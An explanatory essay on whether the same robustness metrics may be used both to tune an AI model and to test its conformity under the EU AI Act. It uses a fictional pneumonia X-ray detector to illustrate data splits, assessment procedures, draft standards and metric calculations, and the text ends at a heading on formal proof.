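# Using the Same Robustness Metrics to Tune an AI Model and to Test Its Conformity

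## Robustness, validation and conformity testing

A robustness metric measures how well an AI model keeps working when its inputs change, such as when a photograph is darker than usual, a sentence contains a typing error, or someone alters a file on purpose to cause a mistake. During training, developers calculate these metrics to help them choose between versions of a model. The European Union's AI Act, a regulation adopted in 2024, also requires the provider of a high-risk AI system (a category that includes many medical devices and much recruitment software) to demonstrate that the system is robust before it goes on sale. The provider is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and sells it under its own name. The conformity assessment is the procedure for demonstrating that the system meets the Act's requirements.

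Engineers can use a robustness metric to tune a model, and the same metric can later serve as evidence that the product may be sold. Using one metric for both purposes saves work and focuses the engineers on what the assessment will measure. The worry is that a model chosen for its high score on a metric will score well on it again in the assessment, whether or not it would work reliably in a hospital.

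### A pneumonia detector as the running example

Suppose a company makes a medical device that flags chest X-rays showing pneumonia. Its model is a classifier, which assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, here "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia". To pass the test, the device must correctly classify at least 90% of noisy images. These are ordinary X-rays to which the tester has added random variation in the brightness of each pixel, at a strength agreed beforehand. The 90% is called the acceptance threshold and is fixed before the test.

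The device, the requirement and the figure are fictional. The AI Act contains no such number. Its robustness provisions set general objectives without metrics or thresholds, as Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) point out in *Lost in Vagueness*. The example also assumes that half of the test images show pneumonia. If only one in ten did, a device that never flagged anything would classify 90% of the images correctly, with or without noise.

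### Training, validation and test data

A classifier of this kind is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters, which are set during training. The developers collect X-rays that radiologists have already labelled. A training algorithm runs a batch of these through the classifier, calculates a loss (a number that grows with the errors) and shifts the parameters slightly to lower it. It repeats this batch by batch, many thousands of times. During training, the developers save copies of the model, known as checkpoints.

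Outside this loop, the developers decide how large each shift should be, what structure the model has, when to stop, and whether to add noisy copies of the X-rays to the training images. Many of these settings are called hyperparameters. The training data are a poor basis for choosing them because a model can overfit, which means it learns accidental details of its training images and does badly on new ones. The team therefore sets aside a second collection, the validation data, and measures each candidate model on it. For the pneumonia device, the team might save twenty checkpoints, add noise to the validation images, count how many of them each checkpoint classifies correctly, and keep the best. The team keeps a third collection, the test data, out of development and uses it only to evaluate the finished system.

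The AI Act includes this three-way split in its definitions, which appear on the European Commission's *Article 3* page. Training data are used to fit the learnable parameters, and validation data to tune the rest of the learning process. Testing data are used for an "independent evaluation" that confirms the expected performance before sale. The validation set may be a separate collection or part of the training set, and that part may change from round to round. A 2026 amendment, published in the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, revised one definition in the article and added two about company size, but did not change the definitions of training, validation and testing data.

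The definitions depend on how data are used, so a dataset labelled "test" can stop counting as test data without being renamed. *Beyond generalization* (Freiesleben and Grote, 2023), a philosophical analysis of robustness in machine learning, describes a common practice in which developers shortlist several models with similarly low validation error, then usually deploy the one with the lowest error on the test data. Using the test data to choose between models is hard to reconcile with the Act's independent evaluation. In the glossary of the FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, data used to compare a small number of trained models count as "tuning data", whatever developers call them.

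If all three collections are split at random from one pool, the test data only measure how the model does on more images from that pool. Freiesleben and Grote cite a real pneumonia model that owed its results to confounding details, such as hooks at the edges of the X-rays, and would probably make diagnostic errors in other clinical settings. Held-out images from the same pool are likely to contain the same hooks. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019), a survey of ways to show that machine learning is safe enough for its intended use, describes an evaluation set that the developers produce independently of the training set. This set can include cases chosen to check a particular requirement, such as deliberately noisy X-rays.

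### Robust in what respect, and against what

Tamponi and colleagues break robustness into two questions: what has to stay stable, and against which changes. Calling a model robust conveys very little without answers to both. They quote an existing standard on neural networks that describes robustness as maintaining performance under any circumstances, which no finite test could establish. From here on, robustness means the ability of an AI system to keep a stated level of performance when its inputs or operating conditions change in stated ways. A perturbation is a defined change to an input, such as noise or blur, and the perturbation set is the full range of kinds and strengths of perturbation that a metric applies.

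The requirement for the pneumonia device is set on its share of correct answers, but it could have been set on a different measure. Tamponi and colleagues note that a shop may tolerate false alarms from a shoplifting detector if it catches most shoplifters, and that a video filter for children may acceptably block some harmless clips. A hospital might care more about missed pneumonia than about overall accuracy. The 90% requirement would not protect it very well, because if half the patients had pneumonia, a device that cleared every healthy patient but missed one pneumonia in five would score exactly 90%.

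A stable model can also be wrong. ISO/IEC 24029-3, a draft international standard, defines stability as producing the same output under specified perturbations. A device that outputs "no pneumonia" for every image meets that definition, but it misses every case of pneumonia.

Freiesleben and Grote add a tolerance, the amount by which performance may change before the model no longer counts as robust. They would set it lower for a model that supports clinical decisions than for one that catches emails from fraudulent academic publishers. Their definition limits the change in performance, whereas the pneumonia requirement sets a minimum. A model that falls from 99% on clean images to 91% on noisy ones meets that minimum, while a model that scores 89% on both fails even though its performance hasn't dropped. Anyone writing a requirement has to decide which of these models should pass.

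Researchers usually separate natural changes from deliberate attacks. Natural changes, such as a new scanner, a different radiation dose or an older group of patients, happen without anyone trying to fool the model. Freiesleben and Grote describe a model for diabetic eye disease that had performed as well as certified ophthalmologists during training. In a field study in Thailand, it could not grade many of the images because clinics had taken them in poor lighting. In a deliberate attack, someone alters an input, usually slightly, so that the model gets it wrong. The altered input is called an adversarial example. Freiesleben and Grote mention that noise too faint for a person to notice can lead a model to classify moles as malignant tumours with high confidence.

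A tester can add random noise to an X-ray without knowing anything about the classifier. Testing against attacks is different because it usually requires an attack procedure, which searches for damaging changes, and a weak search may find nothing where a better one would succeed. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) stress in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* that a good result on one type of change does not establish robustness to others. The pneumonia requirement covers only random noise, so passing it would not show how the device copes with a new scanner or an attacker.

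### Two meanings of "validation"

The word "validation" has very different meanings in machine learning and product engineering. In machine learning, it means repeatedly measuring the model during training so that the development team can adjust the training. Ashmore and colleagues contrast this with software engineering, where validation is an independent assessment of whether a system satisfies the needs of its intended users. Software engineers usually pair it with verification, which checks that a product meets its written requirements.

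Regulators have noticed the conflicting uses of "validation". The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) works towards common approaches to device regulation across countries. Its draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026) has one step for building and tuning the model and a later one for verification and validation, including clinical evaluation. It counts tuning among the steps that concern the model rather than the device around it. The FDA mostly avoids the word "validation" for tuning because US regulations already give it a specific definition. According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory affairs, FDA draft guidance noted that developers may even use the word for data curation.

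The ambiguity could do real harm in a technical file. "We validated robustness at 92%" might mean that the team kept the checkpoint that scored 92% on noisy validation images, or that independent assessors examined the finished device. From here on, "validation" by itself means measuring a model during training to tune it or to choose between versions. The engineering stage always appears in full, as "verification and validation".

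### Two senses of "pre-trained"

"Pre-trained" is similarly ambiguous. From here on, it means that training has finished by the time the assessment starts, so a model that the provider trained in-house qualifies. Tamponi and colleagues describe robustness evaluation as starting from a fully trained and tested system whose performance under standard conditions serves as the baseline. Freiesleben and Grote likewise separate testing robustness, which examines a fixed model, from improving robustness, which produces a new one. If the pneumonia device scores 87% and the team retrains it on noisier images, the next test concerns a different model.

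Many engineers also use the word to mean that somebody else did the training. A device maker can buy another company's model and install it unchanged, or train it further on its own X-rays. Adapting a model to a second task in this way is called transfer learning. The FDA's example is a model for tumours in lung X-rays that developers adapt to find abnormalities in liver ultrasound. The AI Act calls a company that integrates a model into its system a "downstream provider", and the European Commission page shows that the term applies whether the company built the model or bought it.

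A model can fit one of the two senses without the other. For example, a device maker may have finished a model it built in-house, or may still be adapting one it bought from another company. A finished model may also change later. IMDRF lists among the risks of AI devices that performance may degrade when a third-party, general-purpose model inside the device changes. If another company trained the model, the device maker may not know which data or metrics guided the training.

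### What tuning and testing can share

May a company use "the same robustness metric" to tune its model and to test it? That depends on what "the same" covers. Owotogbe and colleagues observe that robustness evaluations can differ in their attacks or input changes, the severity of those changes, the datasets, the metrics and the acceptance criteria. Such differences limit how far evidence from one evaluation supports conclusions in another. For a company that both tunes and tests one product, the concern runs the other way, because too much may stay the same. There are five things that the two uses can share:

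- The metric's formula. Both times, the company divides the number of noisy images that the model classifies correctly by the total number of noisy images.
- The data. Some or all of the X-rays in the test are ones that the team has already used to choose between checkpoints.
- The perturbation set. Both times, the company adds the same kind of noise at the same strength, perhaps to entirely different X-rays.
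- The attack procedure. Where a requirement covers deliberate attacks, the same search method with the same settings looks for adversarial examples on both occasions. Random noise involves no search, so the pneumonia device has nothing to share here unless its requirement grows.
- The threshold. The team stops tuning once the validation score reaches 90%, the figure that the device must later reach in the test.

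The central question is which of these a company can share between tuning and testing before a pass stops being good evidence that the device is robust. Sharing only the formula is little more than agreeing on a unit of measurement. A company that shares everything on the list has, in effect, chosen its model by running the test in advance. A test with new X-rays but the same noise is probably the easiest case to overlook. The images are independent, but the team has had every opportunity to fit the model to that type and strength of noise.

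## What European law requires as evidence of robustness

The AI Act has no provision on using the same robustness metric to tune and test a model. A company that wants to do this has to work out its legal position from general rules on testing, data, documentation and assessment. The EU amended some of these rules in 2026, and the requirements for high-risk systems don't apply yet.

### Which systems the rules cover, and from when

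An AI system can be high-risk for either of two reasons. The first is that its use is among the sensitive ones listed in Annex III of the Act. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives examples such as software that sorts CVs, scores exams or rates people's credit. The second is that the system is a product covered by one of the EU product laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, and that law requires an outside body to assess the product. Medical devices come under Annex I, so the pneumonia device is high-risk if the medical device rules require an outside assessment of it.

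*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), or the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the requirements to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. The legislators explain in the preamble that delays in technical standards and national arrangements for assessment had made compliance more burdensome than they expected.

Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt from the requirements unless their design changes significantly afterwards. If the company starts selling the pneumonia device in July 2028 and never significantly changes its design, it may never have to produce robustness evidence under the AI Act, although the medical device rules would still apply. Systems intended for public authorities, which might include public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

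Device makers also face some uncertainty about future requirements. The amended text on the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) page allows the Commission to limit certain duties, including the one on robustness, where a product law already protects people at least as well. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which products and duties this affects. The EU treated machinery differently, moving it to a part of Annex I where most of the Act does not apply directly. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028.

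### A duty on the whole system

The 2026 amendments did not change the robustness duty, according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page. Providers must make their high-risk systems accurate, robust and secure to "an appropriate level", and the systems must keep up that performance over their whole life. The systems must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies within the system or its surroundings. The European Commission's *Recital 74*, one of the explanatory notes at the start of the Act, links the appropriate level to the system's intended purpose and the state of the art.

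A separate paragraph of Article 15, on cybersecurity, covers deliberate attacks. It requires resilience against outsiders who try to alter a system's outputs, and lists adversarial examples among the threats that providers must address where appropriate. Researchers would say that scores on noisy X-rays and on adversarial X-rays both measure robustness, but the Act treats the first as evidence of robustness and the second mainly as evidence of cybersecurity. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) examines this division and the difficulty of matching legal terms to machine learning terms.

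Under the 2026 amendments, some systems that meet the EU's separate cybersecurity rules for digital products also count as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15. No equivalent provision covers robustness to noise, blur or a new scanner.

Nolte and colleagues also note that the law places its duties on AI systems, while researchers mostly test models. A system also includes the parts around the model, such as the software that prepares the images and the screen on which a doctor reads the result. Article 15 allows providers to achieve robustness through backup or fail-safe plans. The Future of Life Institute's *Recital 75* page gives the example of a mechanism that safely interrupts a system's operation when something unusual happens. A provider can therefore make a device more robust without changing its model.

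Suppose the model in the pneumonia device classifies 87 of 100 noisy X-rays correctly. The company adds a quality check that sends the 20 noisiest images to a radiologist, including 9 of the 13 that the model got wrong. The model classifies 76 of the remaining 80 correctly, which is 95% of the images it handles but 76% of all 100. Whether the device reaches its 90% threshold depends on how the company counts the images sent to the radiologist, which the Act doesn't specify. A team that tunes the model on its own and then tests the complete device might be using the same formula to measure two different things.

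### Testing, data and documentation

The Act's main rules on testing are part of its rules on risk management. According to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, a provider must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, take measures against them and make sure that the remaining risk is acceptable. The provider must test the system both to find the most suitable measures and to ensure that it performs consistently and meets the Act's requirements.

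A test on noisy X-rays could serve either purpose. If the pneumonia device misses many cases, the team may add noisy images to the training data, which makes the test part of tuning. If the finished device reaches 90%, the result is evidence of compliance.

Providers must test during development, as appropriate, and in any event before sale. The tests must use "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's intended purpose. The Act does not define "probabilistic thresholds", but the term presumably covers a required success rate, such as classifying 90% of noisy images correctly, because nobody expects a classifier to be right every time.

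Article 9 is also unclear about how early "prior" has to be. The company could measure its twenty checkpoints, see that the best one scores 92%, write down a threshold of 90% and then run the formal test. The threshold would exist before the test, but the company would have picked a figure it already expected to reach.

Article 10 requires providers who train a model to develop the system on training, validation and testing data that meet the Act's quality criteria (Future of Life Institute, *Article 10*). Among other things, the data must be relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose. These criteria apply to the validation X-rays the team uses to choose a checkpoint as well as to the test X-rays. If a system involves no trained model, they apply only to the testing data.

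Article 3 allows developers to take validation data from the training set but has no similar provision for testing data.

The provider then has to document all this in a technical file. The list of contents on the European Commission's *Annex IV* page includes:

- the validation and testing procedures, with the main characteristics of the data
- the metrics for accuracy and robustness, and an explanation of why the performance metrics suit this particular system
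- test logs, and test reports that the responsible people have dated and signed
- what the provider designed the system to optimise for, and any trade-offs it made to meet the requirements
- where relevant, any pre-trained systems from other companies and how the provider used or modified them

Small and medium-sized companies, and some slightly larger ones, may supply this information in a simplified form.

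A complete file for the pneumonia device should show that the team chose its checkpoint by the share of noisy images classified correctly, and that the final test used the same measure. However, the annex does not explicitly require the provider to record how often the team looked at the test results, or whether the test used the same noise as tuning. An assessor may have to work these out from the logs.

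### Who carries out the assessment

The provider assesses some systems itself. For others, it needs a notified body, an independent organisation that national authorities have approved to assess conformity. Which route applies sometimes depends on harmonised standards. Companies that follow these European standards are presumed to conform once the Commission has cited the standards in the EU's Official Journal.

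The rules on the European Commission's *Article 43* page, together with the 2026 amendments, produce the following division:

| System | Procedure | Requirements apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems in Annex III, if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards | Internal control or a notified body, as the provider chooses | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric systems in Annex III, if standards are missing or the provider has not fully applied them | Notified body | 2 December 2027 |
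| Other uses in Annex III, such as recruitment | Internal control | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices | The product law's own procedure, with parts of the AI Act's notified-body procedure added | 2 August 2028 |

For biometric systems, a provider can also rely on common specifications, which are technical rules the Commission may issue as an alternative to standards. If a system falls under both annexes, the provider follows the product law's procedure.

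#### Internal control

Internal control is self-assessment. DATUREX, a German data protection consultancy, lists the steps on its *Annex VI* page. The provider first checks its quality management system (its written procedures for developing, testing and monitoring products) against the Act. It then examines the technical documentation to assess whether the AI system meets the requirements. It also checks that the design and development process and the plans for monitoring the system after sale match that documentation.

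Article 9 requires the provider to test the system, and under internal control the provider then reviews the resulting file without having to run a new test. The same company can therefore choose the metric, tune the model with it, set the threshold, run the test and decide whether the result is good enough. A maker of recruitment software, for example, could do all of this and put the product on sale without any outsider having seen the figures.

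Relying on self-assessment is an obvious weakness if the worry is that companies will tune their models to the test. The legislators allowed the Commission to require notified bodies for more of the uses in Annex III, after considering how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. Capacity is a serious constraint, because sending every recruitment tool to an outside assessor would be of little use if there were too few assessors. Self-assessment does leave signed reports that the authorities can examine later, but examining them after something has gone wrong is no substitute for having an outside assessor check the test before sale.

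#### Assessment by a notified body

Under the procedure on the European Commission's *Annex VII* page, the provider applies to a notified body of its choice and submits its technical documentation. The body assesses the quality management system and then examines the documentation for the AI system itself. Its powers to look further come with conditions:

1. Where relevant and necessary for its work, the body gets full access to the training, validation and testing data.
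2. It may require more evidence or further tests from the provider. If the provider's tests do not satisfy it, the body must carry out adequate tests itself.
3. It can obtain access to the model, including its parameters, only after it has exhausted all other reasonable means of checking conformity and made a reasoned request.

With access to the data, the body could check whether any X-rays or patients appear in both the validation and the test collections. It could also ask for a test with a different kind of noise, or test the device on its own X-rays. But if the provider's evidence satisfies it, the body doesn't have to do any of this and could issue a certificate without running the device. The procedure gives the body good tools for detecting a model tuned to the test, provided that it suspects a problem.

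The third condition matters more for attacks than for noise, because some attack procedures need the model's parameters to find the most damaging changes. A notified body would have to show that nothing else was enough before it could use these procedures.

The body then either issues a certificate or refuses one and gives its reasons. If the training data fall short of the Act's requirements, the provider must retrain the system before applying again. Annex VII does not require new testing data for the second application. After certification, the body carries out periodic audits, during which it may test the system again.

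#### Medical devices and other products

The AI Act sets out only these two procedures in full and relies on other laws for the rest. The pneumonia device would therefore go through the medical device procedure, which would include the AI Act's requirements. Several parts of Annex VII also apply, including the assessment of the quality management system, the rules on access to data and the model, the power to demand further tests, and the audits.

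Some product laws allow a manufacturer to avoid an outside assessment by following harmonised standards. If the product contains a high-risk AI system, the manufacturer can use this option only if it has also followed standards or common specifications covering all the AI Act's requirements for such systems, including robustness. The amendments clarify that adding high-risk AI to a product does not by itself remove this option.

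Notified bodies that already work under these product laws may also assess compliance with the AI requirements, if the authorities have checked that they meet certain conditions. This arrangement is transitional, and the bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

#### Changes after the assessment

A pass applies to the system that the provider or notified body assessed. The provider needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. On its definitions page, the European Commission describes such a modification as a change after sale that the provider did not plan for in the initial assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

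If hospitals report errors on noisy images and the company retrains the model, whether the retraining counts as a substantial modification depends on how it affects compliance. A change in how the device handles noise could well qualify. For systems that continue to learn after sale, changes that the provider planned and documented at the initial assessment do not trigger a new assessment.

Repeated assessments raise the same question as repeated applications. If the company used its test X-rays to find out why the first version failed, those X-rays helped shape the second version and are no longer a very independent check on it.

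### Does anything in the Act forbid a shared metric?

No provision forbids a company from tuning and testing with the same metric. Article 3 divides data by how developers use them, but there is no similar division for metrics. Article 9 covers tests during development and the test before sale in the same paragraph, and requires metrics defined in advance for both. Choosing a robustness metric at the start and keeping it through the final test fits that wording at least as well as switching metrics at the end.

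The best argument that the Act prohibits tuning and testing with the same metrics rests on the words "independent evaluation" in the definition of testing data. The Act does not define "independent". It can hardly mean that outsiders must evaluate the system, because providers assess most Annex III systems themselves. It could mean that the test data must not have been used in training or tuning. More broadly, it could mean that the test must differ from whatever guided development, which would count against using the same noise and perhaps even the same metric.

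The narrower reading fits the text better, because the word "independent" appears in a definition of data and providers are expected under Article 9 to define their metrics before they test. Still, the requirements do not apply yet, and a notified body might reasonably doubt the independence of a test that uses new X-rays but the same noise the team used to tune the model.

A notified body could also object that the metric is unsuitable. Metrics must be appropriate to the system's intended purpose, and the company must explain in the technical file why its performance metrics are appropriate. That explanation may be hard to write if X-rays in real hospitals vary in many ways and the company has tuned and tested the device on only one kind of noise. The metric would cover too little even if the company had not already used it for tuning.

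By contrast, providers must define the threshold in advance, so the developers will usually know it while they are still tuning the model. The Act therefore makes it quite likely that tuning and testing will use the same threshold.

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a system goes on sale, except for testing in real-world conditions. Read literally, this exclusion would cover all the tuning and most of the testing, but Articles 9, 10 and 15 set requirements for how providers develop and test the systems they sell. The two are consistent if the Act leaves ongoing development alone but requires a provider that wants to sell a system to show that it developed and tested it properly. On this reading, a company that abandons the pneumonia device halfway through development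 does not have to report on its robustness.

In practice, a company may use the same formula and threshold for tuning and testing, but it must keep its test data out of tuning. It gets almost no guidance on whether to use the same perturbation set or attack procedure for both.

### What the standards add

Harmonised standards could fill some of these gaps. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission has asked the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC to write standards for ten areas, including robustness, accuracy, data quality and conformity assessment. When they publish a standard, the Commission reviews it and cites it in the Official Journal if it reflects the law accurately. If a company follows a cited standard, its system is presumed to conform to the law, and authorities that disagree have to show that it does not.

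The European Commission expected the first of these standards to appear in 2026 and planned to start its review after that. A standard on quality management systems, one of the ten areas, could help a company show that its procedures are in order, but it would not specify how much noise an X-ray classifier should withstand.

prEN 18229-2, *AI trustworthiness framework – Part 2: Accuracy and robustness*, is the most important document for robustness. It is still a draft, as the "pr" indicates. DIN, the German standards institute, lists an English draft dated January 2027 on its page *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, has published practical guidance on robustness to use in the meantime, and expects prEN 18229-2 to become the basic standard for assessing accuracy and robustness once it is formally adopted. VDE, a German technology association, expects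 another planned standard, prEN 18285, to set out the phases of an assessment and the types of evidence needed for each requirement.

The delay affects which procedure providers can use as well as what the tests contain. Providers of biometric systems can use internal control only if they have applied harmonised standards or common specifications. Without these, they will need a notified body from December 2027.

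#### Robustness through the life of a system

The draft international standard ISO/IEC 24029-3, dated December 2025, describes in more detail how one metric might be used throughout a system's life. It covers only neural networks, the type of model behind most image classifiers. It is not a harmonised standard and gives no presumption of conformity, although European standards can adopt or refer to international ones.

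Under the draft, work on robustness begins at inception, before anyone builds the model. The organisation specifies its robustness objectives, the metrics, and the type and strength of the perturbations the system should withstand. For the pneumonia device, it would have to justify its choice of noise at this point. It should also set thresholds at inception; if it doesn't, it must set them during design and development, after considering a baseline measurement of performance. A company could therefore see how well an early model performs before deciding what the finished one must achieve.

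During verification and validation, the organisation checks the network against those thresholds. Where possible, it measures the effect of each perturbation separately and then tests meaningful combinations, such as noise on an image that is also too dark. It must justify any division of the test data into smaller groups, since a convenient division could skew the result.

The draft recommends that the content of test sets be independent of the training sets, as far as reasonably practical. The clause doesn't mention validation data, so a test set could satisfy its wording even if the team had already used the same X-rays to choose between checkpoints. The AI Act's definition of testing data is stricter on this point.

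After sale, the organisation regularly collects data from actual use and checks the network against the same thresholds as before. It should also check whether installing the model on particular hardware has affected its robustness, for example because the hardware calculates with less precision. If the network continues to learn, the organisation must assess each update on both the old and the new data. Re-evaluations repeat the original verification and validation.

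Under this draft, reusing a metric is normal, and it makes results comparable over time. Suppose the pneumonia device scored 93% on noisy images before sale and 86% a year later. The hospital can compare the figures only if the company calculated both in the same way. But the data must be new, because last year's X-rays would not reflect this year's patients or scanners.

### The argument about vagueness

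Critics of the Act think it leaves too much to standards and companies. Tamponi and colleagues argue that providers cannot tell from the robustness provisions what they have to demonstrate or how. Nolte and colleagues find important terms in Article 15 unclear. For example, one maker of a pneumonia device could test it with faint noise and require a score of 95%, while a competitor could use heavy noise and require 80%. Both could call their level of robustness appropriate, and a hospital comparing the two scores would probably prefer the first device, even though its test was easier.

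The case for general wording is that the Act covers very different products. Adding random noise to pixels is a sensible test for a system that reads X-rays but not for one that reads CVs, where the relevant changes might be typing errors or an unusual layout. Even within one field, Tamponi and colleagues show that the right test depends on the system's intended use, the type and quality of its data, and the model's design. A single figure in the Act would be too strict for some products and too lax for others. Legislators would also have to amend the law whenever testing methods improved, whereas standards bodies can revise a standard without new legislation.

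Tamponi and colleagues accept that a law for all sectors needs more detailed standards, but they object that the planned standards are also too general. They propose common standards for principles and terms, more specific ones for each field, and a regularly updated collection of tests and benchmarks to which providers could contribute. This would give the makers of pneumonia detectors a shared starting point without imposing their noise test on recruitment software. It would also require a lot of work from standards bodies that are already late, and providers would be tempted to tune their models to the public tests.

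I think the argument for general wording is convincing for metrics and thresholds but much weaker for the independence of a test. The right level of noise depends on the product, but any model could be tuned to the test, whether it reads X-rays, screens CVs or scores credit. Without setting any numerical requirements, the legislators could have made every provider disclose which data, perturbations and attack procedures it had already used in tuning.

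## How the main robustness metrics are calculated

The AI Act lets providers choose the robustness metric, and that choice can determine whether a model passes a test. A pneumonia detector may pass comfortably on one established metric and fail badly on another, even if both tests use the same X-rays and allow the same amount of change to each image.

In the formulas below, x is an X-ray, y is its correct label, and f(x) is the model's answer. The tester adds a perturbation δ (delta) to produce the altered image x + δ. Pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white, and ε (epsilon) is the most that any pixel may change.

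Suppose the company tests its detector on 100 labelled X-rays, 50 of which show pneumonia. It sets ε at 0.03, about 8 steps on the 255-step brightness scale of an ordinary digital image. To add random noise, the tester changes each pixel by a random amount within that limit. The results for this detector are invented.

### Performance drop

Performance drop = performance on normal inputs − performance on perturbed inputs

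The detector classifies 95 of the normal X-rays correctly and 93 of the noisy ones, so its accuracy drops by two percentage points. The tester needs the correct labels and the model's answers, but no access to the model's internals. The test requires only two runs of the model per image. The technical report ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 (ISO, 2021) calls this kind of comparison a contrastive measure.

Under draft ISO/IEC 24029-3, on which voting closed in April 2026, the two datasets may differ in size and come from different sources, so the tester doesn't have to add anything to the images. One dataset could hold X-rays from the old scanner and the other X-rays from a new one, which is useful when the change is hard to simulate well. But the main difference between the datasets must be the change under test. If the new scanner is in a hospital with sicker patients, the drop in performance will reflect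 the patients as well as the scanner.

The size of the drop also depends on the measure of performance. Suppose the detector finds 47 of the 50 pneumonia cases on normal images and clears 48 of the 50 healthy patients. On noisy images, it finds only 43 cases but clears all 50 healthy patients. Accuracy falls by two points, from 95% to 93%. Sensitivity, the share of pneumonia cases that the detector finds, falls by eight points, from 94% to 86%. The detector would meet a requirement that accuracy drop by no more than five points, but not the same requirement for sensitivity.

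### Failure rate on perturbed pairs

Failure rate = number of pairs in which f(x + δ) differs from f(x) ÷ number of pairs

This metric compares the model's answer on each perturbed image with its answer on the original. In the example, noise turned four correct findings of pneumonia into misses and removed two false alarms. Six answers changed, so the failure rate is 6%, three times the drop in accuracy. The drop is smaller because the two corrections cancelled out two of the new mistakes.

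The test doesn't require radiologists to label the images, so the company could run it on 50,000 archived X-rays, which would take 100,000 runs of the model. The draft standard treats the method as a direct test of how a system responds to a known perturbation. It gives examples from text, such as swapping neighbouring letters or adding a random web address to the end of a social media post, then checking that the output stays the same.

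Software engineers call tests of this kind metamorphic. *Enhancing Deep Learning Model Robustness through Metamorphic Re-Training*, a student project report by Mostafa, Lotfy and Togru (2024), points out that the correct output sometimes has to change. A navigation system should respond differently if "turn left" becomes "turn right". If someone mirrors a chest X-ray, a device that only detects pneumonia should give the same answer, but one that also names the affected lung should name the other lung. The tester has to state the expected relation between the two outputs and count any pair that breaks it as a failure.

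#### Why a constant answer scores perfectly

The device that outputs "no pneumonia" for every image has a failure rate of 0% for noise, blur, a new scanner and every possible attack, because f(x + δ) always equals f(x).

The device also has no performance drop, because it gets the same 50 of the 100 patients right on normal and noisy images. The same ISO technical report calls stability a strong indicator of robustness, but a company that uses either metric also needs to set a minimum accuracy, because both metrics measure only the change between two conditions.

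### Robust accuracy

Robust accuracy = number of perturbed images for which f(x + δ) = y ÷ number of images

Siedel, Vock and colleagues (2022) explain in *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* that robust accuracy combines accuracy and stability in one figure because it compares the model's answers with the correct labels. The detector's robust accuracy under random noise is 93%. The company's 90% requirement uses this metric, which takes one run per noisy image to calculate.

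Under attack, the same formula applies to the most damaging image that the tester can find within ε. An image counts as correct only if the attack fails to change the answer to a wrong one. Most attacks look for the δ that maximises the model's loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD), one of the most common, works as follows:

1. Start from the original X-ray or a random point close to it.
2. Calculate the gradient, which shows for each pixel whether a slight brightening would raise or lower the loss.
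3. Shift every pixel by a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If a pixel has moved further than ε from its original value, bring it back to the limit.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, perhaps 30 times, and give the resulting image to the model.

An older attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step of size ε. Suppose PGD leaves the detector with only 12 correct answers out of 100, whereas random noise left 93 correct. PGD used no more brightness change per pixel than the noise did.

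The difference comes from the direction of the change. In *Interpreting and Evaluating Neural Network Robustness*, Yu, Qin and colleagues (2019) plotted how image classifiers' confidence changed as they altered an image by increasing amounts. The classifiers gave wrong answers after very small changes in the directions that attacks chose, but only after much larger changes in a random direction. An X-ray has tens of thousands of pixels or more, and the effects of random changes to them mostly cancel out, whereas an attack chooses changes whose effects add up.

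PGD needs access to the model's internals to calculate the gradient. Other attacks use only the model's outputs but usually need many more runs. With 30 steps, PGD requires about 30 runs per image plus 30 gradient calculations, each of which takes more computation than a run. The measured accuracy is an upper limit on the model's accuracy against the best possible attack, because a weak attack may fail to find damaging changes.

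### Smallest perturbation that changes the output

r(x) = size of the smallest δ for which f(x + δ) differs from f(x)

Robust accuracy counts the images that the model still classifies correctly under a perturbation of a fixed strength. By contrast, r is the smallest perturbation that can change the model's answer for a particular image. An r of 0.04 means that at least one pixel has to change by 0.04 or more before the answer can change. If a company knew the exact r for every correctly classified X-ray, it could calculate the robust accuracy at any ε by counting the images whose r is larger than ε.

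The exact value of r, the smallest input change that alters the model's answer, is very hard to find for a large network, so testers look for upper and lower limits. Any successful attack gives an upper limit. For example, if a change of 0.05 alters the answer, r is at most 0.05. Testers can use the model's local slope to estimate a lower limit.

A classifier calculates a score for each class and picks the class with the highest score. The margin m(x) is the gap between the highest score and the second-highest, and the answer changes when the margin falls to zero. If the margin shrinks by at most L for every unit of change in the image, then r(x), the smallest change that alters the answer, is at least m(x) ÷ L. For example, if m(x) is 2 and L is 50, no change smaller than 0.04 can alter the answer.

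L is called a local Lipschitz constant. To estimate it, the tester calculates the slope at many random points around the image, then applies extreme value theory to the largest values to estimate the maximum. Hydrologists use the same theory to estimate the height of rare floods from records of ordinary ones. The tester needs access to the model's internals and may need hundreds of gradient calculations per image.

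The method's random points may miss the steepest place. If the true slope in the example were 100, the answer would be safe only up to 0.02, below the company's ε of 0.03. The formula gives a guarantee only if L is a proven maximum. If L is estimated, so is the result, and the tester usually can't tell how far off it is.

### Certified robustness

Certified accuracy = number of images for which f(x) = y and a proof covers every δ within ε ÷ number of images

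An attack can show that a damaging change exists, but a failed attack doesn't prove that there is none. Certification provides that proof for each image separately. Its two main approaches require different access to the model and give different kinds of guarantee.

#### Formal proof

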